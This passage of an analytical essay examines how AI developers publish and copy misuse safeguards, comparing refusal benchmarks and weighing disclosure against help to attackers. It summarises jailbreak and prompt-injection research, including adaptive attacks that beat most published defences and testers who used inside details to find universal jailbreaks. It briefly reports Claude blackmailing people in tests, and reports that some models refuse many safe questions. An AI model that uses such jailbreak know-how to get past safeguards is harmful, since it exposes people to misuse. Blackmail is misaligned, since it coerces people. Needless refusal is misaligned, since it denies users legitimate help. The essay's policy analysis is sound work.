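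Google tested the probe from Anthropic's shorter piece, which classifies inputs by the highest running average of its scores. On Google's data, the probe wrongly flagged about 14% of the long harmless inputs and 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Its overall weighted error was 8.6%, compared with 2.6% for the probe Google selected. Google didn't adopt Anthropic's design unchanged, but the publication gave it a baseline to improve on.

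The selected probe combines McKenzie and colleagues' proposal to take the highest average over any short run of tokens with Kantamneni and colleagues' proposal to let the probe learn which tokens to weight. The two-stage arrangement is much older, and Kramár and colleagues trace it to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first stage used little computation to discard most of the picture.

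Google's researchers describe Anthropic's 2026 paper as concurrent work. The two companies published similar systems in the same month and built on some of the same earlier research, so this was neither copying nor independent invention. The overlap suggests that the shorter 2025 piece sped up Google's work, though a team that already knew about probes and cascades might have combined them anyway.

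Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described cascades. Kramár and colleagues call separate monitoring "standard for frontier models", but the system cards they cite for this come only from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's first stage looks for something different from Anthropic's, so neither company seems to have simply copied the other. A shared outline is weak evidence of copying because the idea of a cascade is 25 years old. Stronger evidence would be a developer using the same arbitrary settings as a published paper, or naming its source.

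Reflection, a newer developer, did name one. In November 2026 it released its first open-weight model, Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the first stage of its safety training follows Deliberative Alignment, a method that Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2024. (*Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a research paper, also cites it.) Reflection applied the method in these steps:

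1. A model receives Reflection's safety policy along with a request, and writes several answers with its reasoning.
2. Another model discards the answers that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.
3. A separate model rewrites the remaining reasoning so that it reads like general thinking about safety and not like a recital of the policy.
4. Reflection trains on these examples without showing the policy, so the model has to learn to reason about the principles itself.

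This is the clearest case of uptake I know of in misuse prevention. Reflection, which had no earlier open-weight release, used a method published by its competitor OpenAI, acknowledged this, and reported the result. It still had to write a policy, collect harmful requests and find out which ones its model handled badly. It also added a round of reinforcement learning with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. After that round, the model refused harmful requests 8.3% more often in relative terms, but answered harmless requests 10.5% less often. Merging the safety-trained model with a more capable one then reversed about half of the increase in refusals and much of the drop in harmless requests answered. Reflection couldn't have learned from the OpenAI paper how those stages would interact.

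Gray Swan helped protect Beam by supplying synthetic jailbreaks and examples of prompt injection for training, and other vendors supplied attacks written by people. Gray Swan also tested the finished model, and those results need some caution because a model trained on one firm's attacks may do better on that firm's tests than on another firm's. A developer can buy know-how this way without anyone publishing it. Outside testers could also spread it, since several work for more than one developer. SecureBio, for example, tested versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026 with OpenAI's biology filter turned off. Contracts presumably limit what a tester can tell its other clients, but its staff still learn which weaknesses to look for.

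People also carry knowledge between jobs. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by companies and universities, but noted that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this movement involves misuse prevention. An engineer who built a classifier at one company might build a similar one at another, and the second company may never mention the first, even if its engineers also read the first company's paper on it.

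The published record therefore probably understates uptake. Outsiders can't measure uptake by testing the products, either. When LatchBio tested the major companies' systems, it couldn't separate the effect of their classifiers from that of other safeguards. Even less is known about businesses that build products on a rented model and have to add their own protections. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely, or how well, those businesses add them.

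Tests may spread more easily than defences. Marshall and colleagues published BioTIER in July 2026, and Reflection had used it by November, along with several other outside tests of biological knowledge. Both teams ran their evaluations with Inspect AI, free software that the UK government maintains. A developer can run a test like BioTIER on any model without changing its product.

### How uneven the safeguards remain

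BioTIER measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and answers safe ones. It has 542 questions, all written by specialists with doctorates. SecureBio thinks models should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users. Of these, 249 cover the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain a live high-risk pathogen, and 149 cover dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to ask about. Models should answer the other 144, some of which are deliberately borderline.

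Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times. The share of dangerous questions refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight of Anthropic's models refused more than 90%, OpenAI's main GPT-5 models mostly refused around 70%, and three Mistral models refused about 10%. Among the open-weight models tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%. Reflection later reported 64.6% for Beam, but it used different models to grade the answers, so Beam's lead may be smaller than it looks.

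Strict refusal led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn down many safe questions. It answered only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes were mainly on borderline questions. A competitor that copied Anthropic's whole approach might also copy this problem.

SecureBio repeated the test on one leading model from each of four companies. The table gives the percentage of dangerous questions that each model refused.

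| Model | May 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Within weeks, Gemini had overtaken GPT-5.5 and Grok. None of the four changed by more than about two percentage points on the safe questions, so Google made its model much stricter without making it refuse much more legitimate work.

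These percentages are a fairly narrow measure. The questions contain no jailbreaks, and a partial or inaccurate answer counts as an answer, so a low score doesn't show that a model would be much use to an attacker. Some of the differences also reflect policy, since a developer might reasonably decide to answer some of the dual-use questions, and its models would then score lower on BioTIER even if its safeguards worked as intended. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that refusal rates rank models wrongly on biological research. Their own test uses 47 sets of three questions that differ only in level of risk, which is a better way to find out whether a model recognizes danger or merely reacts to the subject.

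Attacks on safeguards also show large differences between developers. FAR.AI's automated search, for instance, found cheap universal jailbreaks for two of the four leading models it tested and none for the other two. No single test can establish how the developers rank, but it seems safe to conclude that some have much weaker safeguards than others.

### Would copying close the gap?

The gap is large enough that copying could help, but its size doesn't show that the weaker developers lack the knowledge, and several of the BioTIER results suggest other causes.

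Anthropic's own models differ almost as much as the whole field does. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the dangerous questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, far below Sonnet 4.6. Lack of access to another developer's research can't explain these differences, because Anthropic made all three models. Marshall and colleagues attribute them to Anthropic's policy of putting the strongest protections on its most capable models, which makes sense if weaker models give less useful help. Similarly, the change in OpenAI's refusals of biology questions between May and July presumably wasn't due to lost knowledge. OpenAI may have changed a threshold or decided that GPT-5.5 was blocking too much.

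DeepSeek-V3.1 came out in August 2025, months after OpenAI had published Deliberative Alignment and Anthropic had published its first classifier design, but it still had the lowest score of all. Publishing the methods wasn't enough to prevent this. Its developer may have thought the risk was small or preferred to spend the money elsewhere, and the test doesn't show which.

Money can matter even for a developer that wants to copy. In earlier versions of Beam, Reflection kept the safety data and training recipe fixed and increased the safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters. Wrongful refusals fell by nearly half, while performance on harmful requests got about 3% worse. This is one comparison on a preliminary test, but it suggests that a company that can only afford a smaller model could follow the same recipe and wrongly refuse its customers much more often.

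One result does suggest that developers are missing knowledge. On one of BioTIER's themes, most of the 52 models answered every question they should have refused. The theme also accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous questions that the four strictest models answered. All four were Anthropic models, so the developer with the strongest refusals shared this weakness. SecureBio kept the theme's name out of its paper and gives the benchmark only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers. A developer that learns of the problem this way can probably fix it fairly easily.

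Which developers improve their safeguards matters as much as how many do. Someone who is refused by one model can try another, and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions at least some of the time. Adding five more permissive models raised the total only to 388. So moving a strict model from 95% to 99% would do little to keep this information from a determined person, while better safeguards on the most permissive capable models could do more. But many of those models are open-weight, so users can remove the safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability.

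Weak safeguards at one company could also lead others to lower theirs. Stein-Perlman's 2025 review quotes clauses to this effect from three companies' safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic each reserved the right to reduce their safeguards if another developer went ahead without comparable ones, although OpenAI promised to stay more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

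## Does publishing a defence help people defeat it?

Attackers can read whatever a developer publishes for its competitors. A paper on a misuse classifier shows other companies how to build one, but also shows attackers what the classifier checks. The paper reduces misuse overall if it helps those companies more than it helps attackers.

### Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a framework for comparing how much publishing research helps people cause harm with how much it helps others prevent it. They focused mainly on AI research that people could misuse, such as programs that write fake news, but the framework also covers research on defences, since knowing how a detection system works can help someone avoid it.

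Publication gives attackers little if they can't use the knowledge, or if they would have worked it out themselves or heard it from each other anyway. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A novice can't do much with the formula for training a probe, and a well-funded state laboratory could probably work out the main ideas itself.

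The same reasoning applies to defenders. Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrived at similar cascades in the same month, so neither had much need for the other's paper. A newer developer such as Reflection, which built its safety training on a method from OpenAI, is much closer to the Goldilocks zone. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether an effective fix exists, how many more people will work on one after publication, and how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it.

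Researchers often defend a risky publication by arguing that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument, because everyone in a field can make it at once. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make.

### Why software is a favourable case

People who find flaws in software usually warn its maker before publishing them, a practice called staged disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often improves security, for reasons particular to software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

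Flaws in locks can be hard to fix once they are published. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be more like the locks, because it exploits social habits. They gave the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

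This objection is weaker for the safeguards on a hosted model, because the developer can replace a classifier on its own machines without users having to do anything. But retraining a classifier only makes certain mistakes rarer, so it is a less reliable fix than a software patch. The fix also spreads slowly if the safeguard is a downloadable guard model, because each company that runs it has to install the new version.

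Another of their warnings applies directly to guard models. The team that built Grover, a program that generated fake news articles, also built a detector for them. After the detector filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless it trained on many of them. Anyone with a copy of a detector can filter their own output this way, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a reason not to make such systems freely available.

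### The case for openness

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy, and that there should be no trouble if the enemy steals it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The key is a small secret, such as a string of random digits. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, the army changes its keys and keeps using the same kind of machine.

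Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain why computer security experts came to agree with him. They concede that hiding a good design can make an attack harder, since the attacker first has to work out the design, but they object to relying on secrecy. It can give a company a false sense of security, and it prevents friendly outsiders from finding flaws that criminals may find anyway. But Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that published code becomes safer only if people study it and its developers fix the bugs promptly.

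Machine-learning researchers have adopted the same principle for testing their defences. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), researchers should assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works, and anyone who keeps part of it secret should explain why that is reasonable. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) adds that secrecy about a model may not last, because the model may become public or an attacker may build an approximate copy by sending it questions and recording the answers.

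Some early defences for image classifiers hid the mathematical signal that attackers used to find the most damaging change to a picture. These defences looked strong in tests that relied on the signal, but *Wild Patterns* (2017) reports that attackers could easily get around them by working out the change on a substitute model.

Testing a defence against fully informed attackers isn't always enough either. In cryptography, a system that withstands someone who knows everything about it will also withstand someone who knows less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that this can fail in machine learning, because a defence may block the informed attacker's usual tools but not simpler attacks. Developers therefore need to test a defence against both informed and less informed attackers.

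### A classifier has no key

The main argument for secrecy is that a classifier contains nothing like a cryptographic key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) gives the usual conditions for a legitimate secret: the defender can easily replace it, and the attacker can't extract it. A classifier's parameters don't meet these conditions very well, because replacing them means retraining the classifier, and every answer it gives reveals a little about how it behaves.

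Researchers have tried to build learned defences that rely on a secret key. A 2020 paper describes a public method that uses a secret key to transform each image before it reaches a classifier. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector that checks a network's activations for forbidden patterns, and the choice of patterns is the key. Changing the key in the 2020 design requires retraining the model, and the detector's designers also trained their network separately for each key they tested. Retraining for each new key is manageable for a small image classifier but expensive for a large language model.

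A classifier retrained on the same data would probably repeat many of the old one's mistakes, so some old attacks would still work. This differs from replacing a cryptographic key, which makes everything an attacker learned about the old key useless.

An attacker can also search for those mistakes, which is much easier with a private copy of the classifier. Someone with a copy can test as many inputs as their computer can handle without anyone noticing. Otherwise, they have to send every attempt to the developer, who can count the attempts and ban the account.

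A short delay can be useful even if the secret eventually gets out. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones. If so, a one-month delay would cover about a quarter of the time before a similarly capable model was available without effective safeguards. The delay would help less if the attacker could switch to a competitor's less guarded model.

### What happens when attackers know about the defence

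Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the effect of telling attackers only whether an image classifier had been trained to resist attacks, using 181 classifiers and nine attacks. The attackers prepared altered images on a substitute model and then used them against the target. They generally did better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended.

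These figures are the percentage of images that the target got wrong in one of the attacks on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs.

| Attacker prepares images on | Target is undefended | Target is defended |
|---|---|---|
| An undefended model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| A defended model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the developer announces that its classifier is defended, the attacker prepares on a defended model and succeeds 36.41% of the time. If the developer keeps quiet, it can make the attacker guess by occasionally using an undefended classifier. Let $q$ be how often it does this. The best $q$ makes the attacker's two options equally good:

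$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

This gives $q \approx 0.215$, and the attacker succeeds about 36.07% of the time. Secrecy lowers the attacker's success rate by only 0.34 percentage points. Across 18 combinations of attack and dataset, disclosure did not raise the success rate in seven and raised it by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in the rest. The effect is small because an attacker can usually guess that a target is defended. This fits Stein-Perlman's view that developers don't need to hide the existence of such defences.

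Practising on a defended model helped attackers much more. On a collection of small images, the best attack raised the defended classifiers' error rate by 4.6 percentage points when the attacker had practised on an undefended model, and by 17.2 points when the attacker had practised on a defended one. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from a public library. Their results therefore suggest being more cautious about releasing a working defence than about announcing one, although image classifiers may be a poor guide to language models.

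For language models, the evidence is less direct. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes automated searches for attacks, each aimed at a particular defence. Excluding a guard model, the attacks succeeded 71.7% of the time against the defence they were aimed at and 69.5% of the time against the others, so knowing which of these defences a developer used would have helped an attacker very little. The guard model blocked nearly every attack, whichever defence the search had targeted. These figures come from a single run of the experiment.

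Models themselves can also share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that, across 20 open-weight models, jailbreaks transferred better between models with similar internal representations of text. Keeping a model secret therefore gives only partial protection, because attackers may have access to a similar one. The paper recommends putting more effort into safeguards outside the model, such as Anthropic's classifiers.

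### Testing published defences harder

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers who adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

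This is strong evidence that the original tests were too easy. It is weaker evidence that publication helped the later attackers, because they had more resources as well as more knowledge than the attackers in the original tests. Several of the defences added instructions to the model's prompt. Nasr and colleagues found that the attacks that beat these defences were the same types that worked on an undefended model. In those cases, persistence probably mattered more than knowing about the defence.

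The results also show a benefit of publication, which let outsiders check the original claims about the 12 defences. But a company that trusted the reported figures and copied one of the defences before this test might have had almost no protection against a determined attacker.

The closest evidence about a safeguard in commercial use comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes tests by two government institutes. Anthropic gave the testers details of its classifiers' design, its detailed content policy, a list of known vulnerabilities and real-time classifier scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic says the information let them concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers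 to improve model security* confirms that non-public tools and details about the safeguards helped.

So inside information seems to help skilled attackers, but it is unclear how much, because the institutes had no comparison group working without it. The testers also had unguarded versions of the models on which to develop an attack before trying it against the safeguards. Someone who has only read a paper has far less to work with than these testers did.

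Anthropic's bounty programme shows that a published design can still take time to defeat. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for the older system, which had separate input and output classifiers, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The design was probably already public by then, since the system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out the month after the paper. Participants found one universal jailbreak for the newer exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The improved design therefore seems to have slowed attacks, though five jailbreaks are too few to measure the difference precisely.

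### Four things a developer might publish

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging each kind of disclosure separately, since a general idea, working code and a finished tool help different people.

Publishing an architecture helps other developers, and attackers can already guess much of it because cascades are common. The main risk is that a description can show attackers where to look for weaknesses. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues published a design with a visible weakness, an output classifier that was never given the requests. They had anticipated the problem and trained the input classifier to compensate, but this didn't fully work. An architecture is also slow to change once attackers have learned to exploit it.

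A blocking policy is useful to a company without its own experts, and attackers can already learn its broad outline by asking questions and seeing what the model refuses. Publishing more detail increases the risk. Anyone could have guessed a category like "purifying restricted chemicals", but a list of the questions that experts worry about most could show an attacker what to ask. Anthropic has published its broad rules for chemical weapons, while the details it gave the government testers included specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. A developer can also revise a policy quickly, although the classifier then has to learn the new rules.

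A classifier's exact threshold is of little use to other developers, who have to set their own. It doesn't help an attacker much by itself either, but an attacker who also has a copy of the classifier or can see its scores can use the threshold to tell when an attack is good enough to try.

A threshold is the easiest part of a classifier to change, but it works poorly as a secret key because lowering it blocks more legitimate requests and still lets through any attack that scores very low. Publishing how the threshold was chosen is safer and more useful than publishing its value. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Another developer can repeat that procedure with its own classifier, and an attacker learns almost nothing from it.

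A list of known failures carries the most risk. If it includes working examples, even someone with little skill can use them, so it could help many more attackers. Other developers can use the list to check their own systems, but they have to fix any shared weakness before attackers exploit it. People who run open-weight models may never install a fix. *On closed-door AI safety research* mostly argues for more openness, but makes an exception for the details of successful attacks on capable models that are already public. A general description of each type of failure would give other developers much of the benefit with less risk.

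### Publishing a weakness after fixing it

A known failure is useful to attackers only until the developer fixes it, so the speed of retraining affects how long the details should stay private. Retraining from edited rules, as Anthropic does, is fairly quick in principle. Probes are even quicker to retrain, because they are small enough for researchers to train several versions at once.

Some failures need more than retraining. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses that the government testers found, but it restructured the whole safeguard in response to another, because a patch would have stopped one jailbreak without fixing the underlying problem.

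Anthropic briefly mentioned some of these weaknesses in September 2025. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described two types of attack on the older classifiers in more detail, in the paper that introduced their replacement. By then, the information was much less useful against Anthropic's own models. Attacks of these types can also make the model's answers worse. When the researchers tested two of them on graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They warn that this offers little reassurance, because the size of the drop varies and attackers could probably find versions that reduce accuracy less.

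A competitor that had copied the 2025 design was in a worse position, because its classifiers had the same weaknesses and attackers could now read about them. But the same paper included a fix that was easy to adopt, since the competitor could reuse its existing input classifier. Publishing the weakness and the fix together worked well for anyone who kept up with Anthropic's papers. A company that had copied the first paper and never looked for later ones would have been better off with a private warning.

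Waiting has a cost too. While a developer keeps a weakness private, other companies may go on copying the flawed design.

### Could future models learn from the papers?

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include research papers about safeguards. *On closed-door AI safety research* discusses a risk of this that the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". A model that reads many claims that AI systems behave in a certain way may become more likely to behave that way itself. Keeping the research private would prevent this, but the post suggests that the benefits of publishing may still be greater. It also mentions a less drastic remedy, filtering such material out of the training data.

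The worry that publishing a defence helps people defeat it seems fairly weak for misuse prevention. A paper on training a probe contains little information about how AI systems behave. A collection of successful jailbreaks is more troubling, because it contains many examples of a model giving harmful help, but there are already good reasons not to publish one.

A model trained on research about a safeguard might also give better advice on defeating it. Filtering that research out of the training data wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker can paste a published paper into the conversation and ask the model to explain it. Developers can train their models to refuse such requests, but an attacker could use an open-weight model instead.

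## What does publishing cost the developer, and does it speed up AI capabilities?

When a developer publishes a defence, it does the work of writing it up, but its competitors get much of the benefit. Economists call things like published designs public goods, because anyone can use them and one company's use doesn't leave less for others. Companies tend to produce too few public goods because they can't charge for their use.

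### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has built a good misuse classifier and is deciding whether to publish the design. A rival has nothing similar. The numbers here are invented. Building a classifier from scratch would cost the rival 10, and copying a published one would cost 2. The rival's having a classifier is worth 6 to the rival and 20 to society, including the rival's 6. Publishing costs the developer 4 in effort and lost advantage.

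The rival won't build a classifier, because it would lose 4 by doing so (6 − 10). It will copy one, because it then gains 4 (6 − 2). If the developer publishes, society's net gain is

$$20 - 2 - 4 = 14$$

The rival's gain of 4 cancels out the developer's loss of 4, so the net gain of 14 goes to everyone else, including people who will never know that an attack on them failed. The developer therefore has no self-interested reason to publish. A licence fee wouldn't help much, because the rival would pay at most 4, which only just covers the developer's loss.

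The result depends heavily on how much the rival values the classifier. If the classifier is worth less than 2 to the rival, it won't copy it. That may explain DeepSeek-V3.1's very low refusal rate on dangerous biology questions. If the classifier is worth more than 10, the rival will build its own without publication. Publication then saves it 8 in duplicated work, but makes its model safer only if copying is faster than building. Publication therefore improves safety most when the classifier is worth between 2 and 10 to the rival, because the rival would copy it but wouldn't build one itself.

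### Why a company might keep a defence private

The 4 is the hardest number to estimate. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists several commercial reasons a company might consider it large. Business customers want safe and reliable models, so a company gains from being the only one that can offer them. Safer models are also often more useful. A company that expects stricter laws might withhold a defence to comply before its competitors. It might also wait until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit, although competitors could publish the same idea in the meantime.

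Other reasons involve embarrassment. If a company publishes an effective defence that it considers too expensive to use, people will ask why the company isn't using it. Publishing a problem without a solution also looks bad.

These motives are probably stronger for some defences than for others. One reader of the post commented that, as a customer, they would care about a supplier's everyday failures but not about its contribution to catastrophic risk, which falls on everyone. On that view, a company has good commercial reasons to keep a defence against prompt injection secret, because its customers are harmed when it fails. Customers notice a weapons classifier mainly when it blocks legitimate work, so a developer should give up less commercial advantage by publishing how to catch more weapons requests than by publishing how to avoid false refusals.

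The post also gives more innocent explanations, and its author thinks they probably account for most unpublished safety work. Writing a good paper takes time, and companies under pressure put their own products first. Engineers may also think a series of small improvements to a known method isn't worth a paper, and a lot of misuse prevention is work of this kind. For example, a competitor could use information about the bug that let Anthropic's system send extra text after its classifier had flagged a reply, but few researchers would devote a paper to it.

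The author is confident that companies keep some safety research internal, but is much less sure why. He or she acknowledges that the evidence about AI companies is mostly anecdotal, and calls for a study comparing how often companies publish safety research and other research over time.

### Accounts from inside the companies

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, as Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relates. One researcher couldn't imagine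 the company releasing the transformer papers today. (The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design behind most current language models.)

Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A rule against publishing such work would affect robustness research more than most fields, because much of it consists of finding weaknesses. DeepMind said at the time that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

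Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems and later helped break most of a set of 12 published defences, left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish his only by pushing them through regardless of the rules. He blamed DeepMind's leadership, not his colleagues or immediate managers, and chose not to make his specific complaints public.

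The rules haven't stopped DeepMind from publishing defences, or even unflattering results. Its January 2026 paper on probes for Gemini reported that the probes did poorly against disguised attacks. But even a six-month delay can matter, because it is longer than SecureBio's estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models. By comparison, Anthropic's second classifier paper appeared within weeks of the December 2025 traffic it analysed.

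The most direct account of safety work at OpenAI is Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). He spent about a year at the company and helped launch Codex, its coding agent. He saw many people working on safety, and they focused more on practical risks such as bioweapons and prompt injection than on theoretical ones. He wrote that most of this work "isn't published" and that OpenAI should do more to release it.

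French-Owen doesn't explain why the work stays unpublished, and his account of the company fits either kind of explanation. He describes OpenAI as very secretive and says employees paid close attention to Meta, Google and Anthropic. He also describes building Codex in seven weeks, working until 11 or midnight most nights, and a research culture in which people tended to avoid boring or "solved" problems. People who work like that may never get around to writing papers.

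Other OpenAI employees have disagreed about how much pressure there is not to publish, although they were mostly discussing research on threats to human survival. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former policy researcher who said that approval to publish had become harder to get, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. At Anthropic, a prominent staff member said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. A lead researcher there later said that teams were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

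These accounts come from a few people, some of them anonymous, and frustrated employees may be more likely to speak. The accounts are decent evidence that some useful defensive work stays inside companies, but they don't show how much does, or how much is kept there for commercial reasons.

### The example of self-driving cars

Researchers have studied the commercial motive more carefully in the self-driving-car industry. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve company employees who worked regularly with records of crashes and near-crashes. These records could help other companies prepare their cars for rare dangers, but the companies share little beyond what the law requires, which may be a short written report on each crash. The driving datasets they release mostly show ordinary journeys.

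Sandhaus and colleagues wanted to know why companies didn't make more use of existing software for sharing the records. The interviews suggested two reasons. The records are expensive to prepare and reveal a lot about how a company builds and improves its driving software, so even teams within the same company find sharing them difficult. The employees also saw safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage rather than something that should belong to the public. One interviewee, quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research*, called data "the new gold". Another said that companies' cars were driving around the San Francisco area collecting the same data "over and over", a kind of duplicated work that publication could prevent.

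Collections of jailbreaks and flagged conversations are like crash records in that they are expensive to gather and show where a developer's system fails. This may be partly why developers have published the designs of their classifiers but withheld much of the training data. But developers have a security reason to withhold this data that car companies mostly lack, since a crash record doesn't help anyone cause another crash. Car companies may also have a stronger commercial motive to withhold data, because they can't put a car on the road until they have shown that it is safe. Twelve interviews can show how employees think about sharing data, but not how much money a company would lose by sharing it.

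Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a shared virtual platform to which companies could contribute dangerous road situations without revealing the software that handles them. The nearest equivalent for misuse prevention would be a shared test, such as SecureBio's set of biology questions, which developers can use without seeing each other's classifiers.

### What the developer gets in return

The developer's loss of 4 does not include anything the developer gains by publishing. Delaney and colleagues expect companies with a better reputation for safety to attract customers and skilled staff more easily. A published defence supports that reputation better than a press release does, because outsiders can check the defence.

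Openness can also bring bad publicity. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude model had blackmailed people in tests and contacted the authorities about users it thought were breaking the law. One reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* complained that Anthropic had received bad press for being the only company to publish such findings. A developer that publishes a fix along with the weakness probably faces less of this risk.

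Carlini's move is good evidence that publication helps with recruitment, at least for some researchers. He thinks that safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage and that the science of security flaws in machine learning should be open by default. After more than twenty hours of conversations with people at Anthropic, he believed that the company shared this view. (He wrote this before starting work there, and acknowledged that he had received assurances that others might not get.)

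Broader hiring figures are harder to interpret. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers. Google DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki suggests that the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. But current and former employees gave other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers from competitors, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left in 2025, despite the secrecy French-Owen describes. Companies growing quickly from a small base also tend to have high ratios, whatever their publication policy.

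The departures do limit secrecy, because researchers take what they know with them. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, the company that later released Beam. The 2025 post quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". If competitors will soon learn the main idea anyway, the developer loses less by publishing it. The post's author doubts that informal talk reaches developers in China, so a paper may make more difference there.

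Publishing a defence can also improve it. Outside researchers may find flaws that the developer missed, and competitors may publish better versions, as Google did after testing Anthropic's early probe. Anthropic can now learn from Google's designs. This example also suggests that publishing needn't take much effort, since Anthropic had described its probe only in a short piece.

Finally, a serious incident at one company could hurt every AI company, for example if governments restricted AI agents or businesses stopped trusting them. In the invented example, part of the 20 would then go to the developer. If the copied classifier reduced the developer's own expected losses by more than 4, the developer would gain overall from publishing. This is less likely for minor incidents, because a company may gain customers when a competitor has one. If several developers have the same defence, each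 may wait for another to publish it.

### Does this work make models more capable?

Some people worry that safety research also speeds up the development of more powerful AI. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Researchers intended it partly as a safety technique, but it also made language models into useful chatbots, whose revenue paid for more capabilities research.

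Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely tests of safety track general ability. They began with a table $B$ of scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put all the tests on a common scale. They then found $PC_1$, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This gave each model $i$ a single score:

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

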